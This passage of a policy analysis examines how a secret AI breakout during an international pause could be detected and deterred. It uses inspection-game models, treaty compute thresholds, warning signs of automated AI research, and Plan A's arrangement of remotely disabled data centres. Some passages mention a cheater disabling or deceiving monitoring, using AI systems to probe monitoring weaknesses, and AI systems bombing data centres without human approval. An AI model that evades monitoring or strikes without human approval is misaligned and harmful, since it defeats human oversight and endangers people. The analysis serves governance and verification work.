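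MacAskill and Moorhouse expect automated industry to grow very fast eventually, but their figures imply a delay. New high-tech factories take roughly one to three years to build, and in one of their examples the number of automated factories doubles about every two and a half years. They calculate that insect-sized lethal drones, one for every person on Earth, would fit in one large aircraft hangar, and infer that someone might build such a force quickly and in secret. The calculation shows that the drones would be easy to store, but it doesn't explain how a small project would make billions of them. A state could give the designs to its existing arms factories, but many more people would then know the secret.

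Weapons research takes time too. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast, leading by 2040 to capabilities nobody had expected until far beyond today's planning cycles. Such sensors might endanger submarines, but even with the tenfold speedup, the example spans ten years, which is a long time to hide a project.

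A small cluster also limits the number of AI workers. If each chip runs one AI expert, a third of the 500,000 chips could run about 167,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world has roughly ten million human researchers. After three doublings, the same chips could run about 1.3 million AI experts, and after seven, more than 20 million. The objection that a hidden project has too few workers is therefore strong if governments find the project early or its progress slows, but weak if it stays hidden through several accelerating doublings.

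Rivals may also be able to neutralise a lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Leads have been hard to keep so far. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure, and $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, but did not gain a durable lead in capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a lagging state could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

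But most of these remedies require rivals to know that the project exists. They can't learn from a model nobody has released, or sabotage a site they haven't found. The American lead shrank while companies were selling access to their models and much of the research was public. A covert lead would probably last longer, at least until rivals discovered the project.

The shape of progress also matters more when a decisive lead takes more doublings. If two are enough, the project reaches a decisive lead between months 22 and 27 on any of the curves. If it needs seven, it takes until month 47 on the accelerating curve, month 84 on the steady one, and after 15 years on the fading one. A damaging cyber capability might take only a few doublings, while defeating nuclear deterrence would probably take many more, along with a lot of manufacturing. An agreement that has to prevent both has less time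 than one that only has to prevent a strategic monopoly.

### Acting on weak evidence

An early warning helps only if governments act on it, and the signs are weakest when a project has just begun. A small site uses little power, employs few people and has produced nothing unusual.

Most early alarms could be false even with good monitoring. Suppose inspectors watch 1,000 suspicious sites, of which 50 are covert projects, and look for a sign that appears at 60 percent of covert projects and 10 percent of innocent sites. They will see it at 30 covert projects and 95 innocent sites, so only 24 percent of the sites that show the sign will be covert projects.

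A false alarm can do great harm. If governments respond by restarting their own development, they bring back the race that the agreement had stopped. Some might go further. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, and they expect that fear of a rival's AI monopoly could tempt leaders into similar preventive attacks. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. Even a true alarm doesn't by itself justify the most drastic response. China did test a bomb in 1964, but the United States held back and the two countries have never fought a nuclear war.

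A simple comparison shows when waiting for better evidence makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that the suspected project is real. Let *D* be the extra damage that a real project does while governments wait, and *F* the damage from acting against an innocent site. If the wait would settle the question, waiting costs *p* · *D* on average, and acting now costs (1 − *p*) · *F*. Acting now is better when

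p > F / (F + D)

The table shows how confident governments should be before they act, assuming that a false alarm does as much damage as one extra doubling by a real project and that better evidence takes 12 months to collect.

| When the sign appears | Fading | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Month 12 | 55% | 50% | 44% |
| Month 24 | 59% | 50% | 35% |
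| Month 36 | 63% | 50% | 24% |

An alarm with a 24 percent chance of being real is too weak to act on in every case in this table except month 36 on the accelerating curve, where the decision is close. If a false alarm does as much harm as three doublings, the confidence required to act rises to 75 percent at the start and to 49 percent in month 36 on the accelerating curve.

The calculation changes greatly if the project might gain a decisive lead while governments wait. If such a lead would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a 5 percent chance that the project is real is enough to justify acting. People who think a lead of a few months could be decisive will therefore want to act on evidence that others consider far too weak. Governments also won't know which row of the table applies, because a sign that inspectors have just found may come from a project already in its fourth year.

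They would have little time to argue about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's events happening ten times as fast. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

Governments can act on weaker evidence if the action does little harm. If an unnecessary inspection does only a tenth as much damage as an extra doubling, it is worth requesting at the start of a project even if the chance that the country is cheating is only 9 percent. This is one reason to prefer the graduated consequences that Daley recommends, which could begin with closer inspection or a suspension of market access. But inspections always do some harm, because they expose commercial and military secrets. A country that had to admit inspectors at every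 9 percent suspicion would be innocent about ten times out of eleven, and might come to see the requests as spying.

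## How much monitoring deters a hidden advance

Inspections must be frequent enough to deter cheating, but cheap enough that both governments keep paying for them. Economists model this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who has a reason to break the rules. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), researchers have applied these games to tax audits, fare evasion and arms control. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan combines an inspection game with a model of AI progress to work out how much monitoring would deter a secret advance during a pause, and how long two governments would keep paying for it.

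### How fast a follower catches a leader that has stopped

Gan's model has a leading country and a follower. An index, F, measures capability. It is 0 when a country reaches the Automated Coder and 1 when its AI surpasses top human experts in every field. While the leader works on better models, its capability rises at a speed of

φ(F) · (x · K)^0.5

Here K is the country's compute, x is the share of it used for capability research, and φ(F) is research productivity, which rises as the models get better at helping with research. The formula resembles the growth law for software efficiency, except that compute grows too. Gan assumes that research productivity rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1 and that compute doubles every six months. Because of the square root, compute growth alone doubles the speed of research every year. A leader at full speed completes this takeoff period in 18 months,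 about 15 of them in the first half of the index.

The follower starts six months behind, or 0.058 below the leader on the index, and advances at a speed of

own research + δ · gap

The follower's own research obeys the same law as the leader's, but is only 13 percent as fast at the same capability and date. The second term is diffusion, in which the follower closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, here 10.6 percent, by learning from what the leader has already done. Much of China's progress today comes from training on the outputs of American models and using methods that Americans discovered, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

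If the leader halts and the follower continues, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. At its initial speed it would take less than eight months, but 81 percent of its progress at first comes from diffusion, and the closer it gets, the less it has left to copy. It must cover the last stretch mostly through its own slow research.

If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be

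ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts. Gan uses this relationship in reverse. The AI Futures Project judged that the United States leads by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted. For the catch-up time to be twice a six-month lead, u must be about 3.9, which means that diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. A four-month lead would imply 94 percent, and an eight-month lead 58 percent. Nobody has measured the share directly.

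### Why the time to respond shrinks

In a mutual pause, both countries stop capability research, so the gap between them stays the same. But their compute keeps growing. After a year of compliance, each has four times as much as at the start, and any secret research would run twice as fast. In an example from Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a lab that started a year late could repeat its full-speed progress with an eighth of its compute, whereas it would have needed half if it had started on time.

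A follower that cheats on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to reach the halted leader. One that cheats after a year of compliance needs 8.6 months, and one that cheats after two years needs 5.7. Catch-up time falls more slowly than research speeds up because most of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion, which doesn't depend on compute in the model.

A fixed deadline for detection therefore stops working over time. Suppose the parties agree that inspectors must find any violation within a year. That is barely fast enough for a violation that begins on the first day of the agreement, even if the leader can restart immediately. A follower that starts cheating in month 12 catches up with the leader between months 20 and 21. If inspectors find the project in month 22, ten months after it began, they have met the deadline, but the follower is already ahead.

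Governments would still have good reason to want a long pause. In Gan's simulations, a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. A 12-month pause in which both countries do safety research reduces the risk to 27 percent, and a 36-month pause reduces it to 2.3 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff period also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79 percent instead of 7 percent.

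### The least monitoring that deters cheating

In the inspection game, each government values survival at 1 and full strategic control, meaning the upper hand over its rival, at another 4. The governments share control equally if both pause or both race, but one that breaks out takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI reduces a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

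| Outcome for a government | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out while its rival pauses (T) | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival breaks out (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each government does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If the other pauses, advancing yields a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if the other advances, it yields 1.0 instead of 0.6. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

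Monitoring turns a secret advance into a gamble. Let m be the number of findings per month that inspectors would make on average if a country cheated, and let w be the response window in months. The chance that a cheater escapes detection for the whole window is e^(−mw), in which case it gets T. If inspectors catch it in time, the other government restarts its own programme, because racing is better than watching a rival win, and the cheater gets only R. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

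C ≥ e^(−mw) · T + (1 − e^(−mw)) · R

Solving for m gives

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

The quantity ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breakout is. With these payoffs it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

Gan's example has no delay between discovery and restart, so on the first day the follower's window is its full catch-up time of 12 months. Deterrence then requires a detection rate of 0.383/12, or about 0.032 a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a covert project and would have only a 32 percent chance of finding it within the window. That is just enough to deter, because a 68 percent chance of 3.2 and a 32 percent chance of 1.0 are worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying.

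A government that cheated despite this level of monitoring would still succeed about two times in three, so the monitoring protects the other country only if the potential cheater weighs its options roughly as Gan does. Cutting the cheater's chance of success to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings a month, six times as many as this level produces.

### The most that governments will pay

Monitoring costs each government 27 · m in the example. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither government will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The least monitoring that deters must not exceed this limit:

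0.383 / w ≤ 0.056, so w ≥ 6.9 months

Gan calls 6.9 months the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below it in month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on the two governments can't sustain the agreement voluntarily.

| Months of compliance | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Average wait for a finding (months) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
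|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 15 | 0.70 |

In month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each government would have only 0.70 left after paying them, compared with 1.0 from racing. *Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence is likely to slow AI rather than halt it permanently, and the table shows one way deterrence could end. The agreement might fail even before month 18.9, because a government that expects its rival to race does best by racing too.

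Neither government would spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause, which limits how much protection monitoring can provide. If both spent their entire gain and one cheated from the first day, inspectors would have only a 49 percent chance of catching it before it drew level. Reducing the cheater's chance of success to 10 percent would cost each government 5.2, about twice what the pause is worth.

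### What changes the date

Gan varies the example to see how far month 18.9 moves.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
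| Follower's own research is 27% as fast as the leader's | 8.0 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never works |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Takeoff period lasts 36 months | 19.1 |

With cheaper monitoring, the game stops applying at month 31.8 because less of the 36-month pause then remains than a cheater would need to catch up. Response time also matters a great deal. If governments took six months to respond, as in the first section's worked example, deterrence would require a catch-up time of at least 12.9 months. The follower needs less than that even on the first day, so the agreement could not begin. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could begin but would last only until about month nine.

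Shared safety research helps deter a breakout even though it doesn't slow a cheater. In the simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, this reduces the risk when both countries pause from 10 percent to 6.8 percent and raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout becomes less tempting, and governments will give up more to prevent one, so a window of 5.4 months is enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which an agreement is more stable when it reduces the risk of catastrophe more and gives a defector a smaller advantage. The size of the benefit is uncertain because nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

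The breakout window between similar rivals is short from the start. A follower that has the leader's compute but is six months behind relies on its own research, which doesn't slow as the gap closes. It catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the critical window to about 3.4 months, which makes an agreement between them possible. If the countries also have equal capability, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. No amount of monitoring deters this if being ahead is decisive in itself. Even if the cheater needs a six-month lead, the window is too short for an agreement at the baseline cost.

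The follower in the main example may be unrealistically weak. Its research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. According to an estimate cited earlier, the United States has about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure. By the square-root rule, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would do research 32 percent as fast. Gan's results for followers at 27 and 42 percent of the leader's speed suggest that the agreement would last between 2.5 and eight months.

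The result for a slower takeoff is less reassuring than it looks. Gan doubles the length of the takeoff period but still assumes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. Those two numbers largely determine the window, so the date could hardly move much.

### Payoffs that nobody has measured

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, a breakout would be more tempting, the critical window would rise to 8.9 months, and the agreement would last only until about month 11. The breakout payoff also assumes that the cheater takes complete control. If it ended up with less than 78 percent, the payoff would fall below 2.5, and a government would comply even without monitoring.

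The simulation's results are hard to reconcile with complete control. A follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader after 12 months. It then has nobody ahead to copy, and its own research is slow. When the leader restarts on schedule in month 36, it overtakes the follower and completes the takeoff period first, in month 39.6. A breakout therefore matters in this example only if a temporary lead is useful, perhaps for a crippling cyberattack. But by the same equations, if the leader stayed paused for five years, as in Plan A, the undetected follower would finish first, around month 48.

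The results also depend heavily on the assumed risks. In the game, a race has a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 80 percent in the simulation. With the simulation's risks, the leader would rather stay paused and lose than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible and monitoring can't deter anyone. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement works from then until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, avoiding a race is worth so little that the agreement lasts only about three days.

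*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AI race in which the danger of catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. A player that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe, so even the prospect of a far worse disaster doesn't make it more cautious. In the paper's nuclear case, a country that waits can avoid the war, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In Gan's model, governments respond to the danger because they can stop together, which cuts the risk from 40 percent to 10 percent. Monitoring can therefore support restraint only if restraint reduces the risk.

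Real inspections would also be messier than those in the game, where every finding is true and public, and the only drawback of monitoring is the resources it uses. Real inspections expose secrets, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that this is why arms control is so rare. Including that drawback in the game would shorten the agreement. Repeated renewals might lengthen it, since governments that expect to deal with each other for years have more to lose by cheating.

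### What a stronger feedback loop would change

AI's help with research only slightly shortens Gan's estimate of the catch-up time. During the first catch-up, the follower rises by 0.058 on the index, which makes its research 10^0.058 times as productive, a gain of about 14 percent. Without that gain, it would catch up in 12.5 months instead of 12. Without compute growth, it would need about 15 months, no matter when it started. The window shrinks during the pause entirely because the parties keep adding chips.

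In the model, the follower can also cheat with all of its usual compute, whereas a covert project has only the chips it can hide. If those chips came to a tenth of the follower's compute and never increased, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about 24 months on any date. Even this estimate may be too short, because the model assumes that a project with fewer chips learns from the leader just as quickly.

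A stronger feedback loop would matter most after the follower had caught up with the leader. In the table, the rise in research productivity over the takeoff period varies, while Gan's other numbers, including the size of the initial gap, stay the same. In this scenario, the follower cheats with its full compute from the first day, inspectors never find out, and the leader restarts in month 36.

| Rise in research productivity | Takeoff at full speed (months) | Follower draws level | Leader finishes | Follower finishes |
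|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold (Gan's assumption) | 18 | Month 12 | Month 40 | Month 45 |
| 100-fold | 12 | Month 12 | Month 38 | Month 39 |
| 1,000-fold | 9 | Month 12 | Month 37 | Month 34 |

The follower catches up with the leader at about the same time in every case because the gap is so small, but what it gains by catching up depends heavily on the size of the rise. With a tenfold rise, it finishes five months after the leader, even though it can copy again once the leader has passed it. With a thousandfold rise, it finishes two months before the leader restarts, which makes the complete control assumed in Gan's payoffs much more plausible.

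A stronger loop would also reduce how many months of secret work a decisive lead requires. Suppose two equal countries pause at the Automated Coder, and a cheater wins only by completing the takeoff period. If that takes 18 months, the agreement lasts until month 22.8. If a stronger loop shortened it to six months, the window would be below the critical 6.9 months on the first day, and the agreement could not begin. Halving the cost of monitoring would let it begin and last until about month 11.

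## Agreement terms and warning signs that buy time

Governments can choose how much AI research a cheater would still have to do after an agreement begins, though not how quickly that research compounds. The amount depends mostly on how capable AI already is at that point and on what everyone may keep improving under the agreement's terms.

### Where to draw the line

Scher and colleagues propose a halt well below the level at which AI automates research. Their draft treaty caps training runs at 10^24 operations. Further training of models that predate the agreement must stay below 10^23 operations, which makes it harder to turn them into better researchers. Runs above 10^22 operations are monitored and may use only methods on an official list, so an unlisted method in the code would give inspectors evidence of forbidden research.

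These numbers fit the largest cluster that anyone may own without inspection. Sixteen H100s working at 40 percent of their peak would need about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations, six months for 10^23 and five years for 10^24. Better algorithms would soon let a cluster of that size do more. If the operations needed for a given capability keep falling threefold a year, after two and a half years a single chip could do what 16 could do when the agreement was signed. A big discovery could have a similar effect at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed 7.2-fold, about as much as two years of ordinary progress.

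Plan A sets its capability limit much higher, at the level of top human experts, so every party that complies ends up with AI that can do research. The plan allows this because its safety work depends on those AIs. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, developers would first set independently trained AIs to monitor one another, then build expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, and then have vast numbers of them look for designs whose safety people can understand or even prove. If this fails, the pause can continue indefinitely. Scher and colleagues consider this an irresponsible gamble because early systems may not be controllable, and the more capable ones that could solve the problem would also be more dangerous.

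A lower limit on AI capabilities may mean giving up less than it seems. Rodriguez and Cox report that even if AI stayed at today's level, it would transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. A lower limit is also clearly better for breakout time, because the AIs that Plan A needs for safety research are the ones a cheater would most want.

A third option is to forbid automated self-improvement. In their strategy for deterring bids for AI dominance, Hendrycks and colleagues single out fully autonomous AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion, and distinguish it from research in which AI only assists. A rule against it would target the feedback loop and leave most useful AI alone. But companies automate research gradually. If people kept doing 5 percent of the work, Amdahl's law implies that a team could still work up to 20 times as fast, and the lab could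 truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous. A stricter rule would have to specify how much AI assistance is allowed.

A limit on operations is cruder than a ban on self-improvement, but inspectors can check it by counting chips and the hours they run. The draft treaty also avoids arguments about motive, because the parties would presume that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. A ban on self-improvement would probably work best as an addition to such limits.

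### When to start

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, worries much more about hidden projects if the agreement begins when the Automated Coder arrives or later. He thinks things look very good if it begins a year before, as in the scenario, and better still if it begins much earlier. But he also expects governments to be more ready to act later, once AI has had larger effects on the world. Waiting could therefore make an agreement more likely but less effective.

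An early start helps inspectors partly because they can keep track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. In a post on how to catch covert projects, MIRI guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped work, frontier algorithms would improve at about a third of their current rate. Inspectors could interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors in their former companies. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, set a precedent by keeping former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

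Watching researchers stops working once a model can replace them, because a government can copy the model to a secret site without anyone leaving a job. MIRI gives this as one of its main reasons for wanting an agreement soon. Its post assumed that AI was not yet driving AI research, which is hard to maintain after METR's findings at Anthropic. But people there still do the most important parts of the work, so watching researchers would still slow a cheater down.

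There may be little time left to reach an agreement. If Kokotajlo's latest forecast is right, full automation will come two years before the deal in his scenario. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stopgap that needs no treaty. From January 2027, AI companies would use at most 15 percent of their compute to make AI more capable and the rest for customers, safety research and other work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Governments should use that year to put a lasting agreement in place.

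Capping the share of compute used for capabilities research could plausibly buy a year if the cap begins shortly before an intelligence explosion. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company devotes 64 percent of its compute to capabilities research before the cap. In *Plan A*, a list of open research questions, Larsen (2026) estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute slows an intelligence explosion sixfold, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. At that rate, cutting the company's share to 15 percent would make research about three times slower, so six months of work would take 18. But companies would keep all their chips and could switch them back to research at any time. Larsen and Dean also acknowledge that capabilities research is hard to define precisely.

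### Limiting methods or limiting chips

AI can improve through better methods or more chips, and an agreement can restrain one more than the other. Plan A restrains methods because a hidden project can copy a method but not a data centre. Under the plan, permitted compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so a hidden cluster of fixed size becomes a tiny share of the total.

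Scher and colleagues object to measuring the danger only by the share of all chips that escape monitoring, because the number of those chips also matters. Whether they are right depends on the threat. A rival's share of the world's compute matters a great deal to a government that fears the rival will get ahead. But if the government fears that someone will build an AI nobody can control, the number of hidden chips matters more, and building new data centres elsewhere doesn't reduce it.

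Tom Davidson makes a different objection in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He compares Plan A to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood, because if the deal collapsed, everyone could switch the new chips from permitted work to a race. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. For an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030, the table shows how long it would take if it started later, under this estimate, Larsen's sixfold estimate and the square-root rule from earlier sections.

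| Effect of ten times the compute | Duration in 2033 | Duration in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times as fast (square root) | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 5 times as fast | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 6 times as fast | 10 days | 7 hours |

The figures for 2040 are hard to take literally, since some research steps have to happen in sequence no matter how many chips a lab has. But even five weeks is far less than the six months governments needed to respond in the first section's worked example. A cheater could also use its declared data centres instead of a secret cluster, as long as it disabled or deceived the monitoring for a few weeks.

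The agreement would let unused methods accumulate, as well as chips. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A defector could adopt all the banned algorithms at once. During the 2030s, more countries and companies would also become able to start a fast explosion.

How much Plan A's extra chips matter depends on what would happen without the plan. If an ordinary race were 99 percent likely to end in extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if scarce compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction were only 10 percent, the extra chips could create the danger the plan was meant to avoid. People who expect compute to limit the feedback loop therefore have the most reason to worry about the chips.

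### A threat to destroy the data centres

Plan A would address this danger by making the response almost instant. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working without regular permission messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada under the same arrangement with the United States. If either side cheated, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

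Davidson doubts that inspectors could reliably detect a violation within days, especially if the cheater had millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. The cheater could also keep copying its latest model to a safe place, so it would still be ahead after losing its data centres.

His greatest concern is that the victim might not carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters a nuclear first strike, but here it could deter a country from punishing a cheater, because the cheater would destroy its data centres in return. If the United States cheated, China could either destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its chips and join the race. Destruction would also weaken China's relative position. In 2040 it would have roughly half as much compute as the United States, but only about a tenth as much if only the older chips that both sides keep in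 storage survived. To prevent a quick recovery, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would be much of the economy.

Davidson suggests that very reliable AI systems could bomb a violator's data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible and the response faster, but a false alarm could wreck both economies before anyone checked it.

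Plan A also brings China almost level with the United States in compute and gives it access to the same published methods. According to Gan's model, this would shorten the response window.

### Freezing the chips instead

The obvious alternative is to stop building AI chips and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If such a deal collapsed, the race would resume with no more hardware than before. Governments are also used to controlling physical objects. Larsen accepts that limiting compute would address Davidson's concern and be easier to enforce than Plan A's limits on algorithms. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion thinks heavily restricting the chip supply could buy 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another would dismantle the chip industry, an option Scher and colleagues considered and rejected.

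Davidson sees two drawbacks. The first is that developers with less compute might switch from large models that reason in readable text, which are easier to supervise, to smaller models that reason in a form people can't read. The second is that improved software leaks, although governments could again favour methods that are hard to copy, such as those that work well only at large scale. Such methods would protect better against small hidden groups than against a state, whose hidden cluster might be large enough to benefit from them.

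Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but he leans towards freezing chips first because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments could build more compute later if they found they needed it to make AI safe. If they built it first and then found that they couldn't monitor it, they would have to destroy valuable data centres, which they would be very reluctant to do.

Restricting methods slows a state that uses a hidden cluster, while restricting chips slows one that uses its declared data centres to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues' halt restricts methods strictly but lets factories keep supplying chips to monitored sites, so it would have some of Plan A's problem with idle hardware.

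### Whether to publish the research

Plan A's requirement to publish AI research seems to give hidden projects the findings they lack. The AI Futures Project wants the research published so that other countries can see what each lab is doing. It also expects companies to invest less in new methods if their rivals can copy them immediately.

One critic in the discussion argued that sharing ideas speeds up research far more than this would slow it down. Google published the transformer, for example, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. The critic would let only researchers with security clearance learn advanced methods and would punish anyone who passed them on, much as the United States has long controlled research on nuclear weapons and military radar. The United States and China would also place officials in each other's labs. Someone replying on the project's behalf argued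 that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

Publication may also attract research instead of discouraging it, because scientists like to publish and companies that let them can recruit better scientists. According to another participant, Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress will have to come from regulation. Publication also can't be undone, whereas a government that starts with secrecy can still release a method later.

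Secrecy would do less to stop the cheaters who matter most, though, which are the American and Chinese governments. If their officials were stationed in each other's labs, both governments would know the secret methods and could pass them to their own projects. The rule would mainly stop smaller countries and private groups.

A complete research ban would have a different drawback, because governments would gradually lose any sense of what a hidden project could achieve. MIRI mentions that a closely supervised shadow project, with only as many chips as a cheater might have, could try to find out. MIRI is ambivalent about this idea. The shadow project would produce the methods that the ban was supposed to prevent, and someone might steal them.

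### Leaving openly

A state can also break out by withdrawing from the agreement. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. If a country that never signed acquires enough chips to match the signatories and begins to build, Finke reasons, the signatories need to be free to respond before it overtakes them. The notice period therefore matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. It is shorter than the notice period in about seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites.

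An announced withdrawal reduces detection time to zero. The remaining parties are safe if

response time < notice period + time from exit to a decisive lead.

If the other parties need six months to respond and get four months' notice, they can respond in time only if the departing state takes at least two more months to break out after it leaves. It would probably take that long if it still had to build data centres. Under Plan A it might already have them, and Davidson estimates that an intelligence explosion in 2033 could take two weeks. An agreement that lets chips accumulate therefore needs a much longer notice period than one based on construction times.

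A long notice period protects the parties that stay, but a government that felt trapped while an outsider caught up might cheat instead of waiting. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier. Notice helps less if the departing state has already been cheating and announces its exit only when it is nearly ready, so inspections would have to continue until the notice period ends.

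Open withdrawal can still lead to disputes. North Korea announced its departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, changed its mind before the notice period ran out, and left in 2003, but many countries don't recognise its exit. Governments that disagreed about whether a state had left an AI agreement would lose some of the time the notice period was supposed to give them.

Finke proposes that the whole agreement end after five years, with an optional two-year extension, unless the parties have agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits. This would give them a deadline for deciding what counts as safe. But Finke acknowledges that developers who expected no extension could spend the last year preparing to race. Idle chips would make that preparation easier.

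### Signs that AI is taking over the research

Better models are a late sign of a research feedback loop, because much of the acceleration may come near the end. Changes in how a lab works should appear earlier. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects, several of which can be measured without waiting for a new model.

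One warning sign is a rise in the share of research spending that goes to compute. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on staff and $3 billion, or 75 percent of the total, on compute. If AI let the lab halve its staff costs and spend the savings on compute, that share would rise to 87.5 percent. The share could also rise because the lab was planning a larger training run or had struggled to hire. A rise is stronger evidence that AI is replacing researchers if staff numbers fall and the work doesn't slow down.

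How researchers spend their time is more direct evidence. Software could record the hours they spend writing code, planning experiments and checking AI's work. If they spent less time checking while the amount of AI-written work kept growing, either the checking tools had improved or people had stopped looking closely.

The lab's use of its own models is probably the best early sign, because AI systems doing research need chips to run on. Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift compute towards this internal use. A company may give its staff a model months before releasing it, so outsiders who judge by public models can underestimate how much help its researchers have. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, companies would log every job on their chips, including the model and user, and publish a breakdown that independent auditors had checked. The logs would need to distinguish research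 by AI agents from safety tests and from the practice attempts that models learn from, since all three count as internal use.

Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking which actions AI may take without human approval. A lab would have to decide to let AI start large experiments or choose research priorities by itself, so a fall in chip prices couldn't explain such a change.

A hostile state could see very little of this from outside.

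| Sign | What automation might change | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending against staff | Compute takes a larger share | A rough ratio, from construction, power use and hiring |
| Number of researchers | Hiring slows or staff leave | Job advertisements, public profiles and published papers |
| Use of compute | More chips run AI researchers | Perhaps higher prices or tighter limits for customers |
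| Researchers' time | Less coding and more checking | Almost nothing without an informant |
| Permissions for AI | Fewer actions need human approval | Almost nothing without an informant |
| Unreleased models | Staff use much better AI than the public | Little before a release, leak or theft |

Chan and colleagues think that independent groups could start by tracking headcount and the distribution of compute, using public sources. This may work for companies that recruit openly and sell their models, but a covert project would do neither. Its power use would be harder to hide, since 500,000 H100s would draw about 350 megawatts for the chips alone. However, a power reading wouldn't show what the chips were doing.

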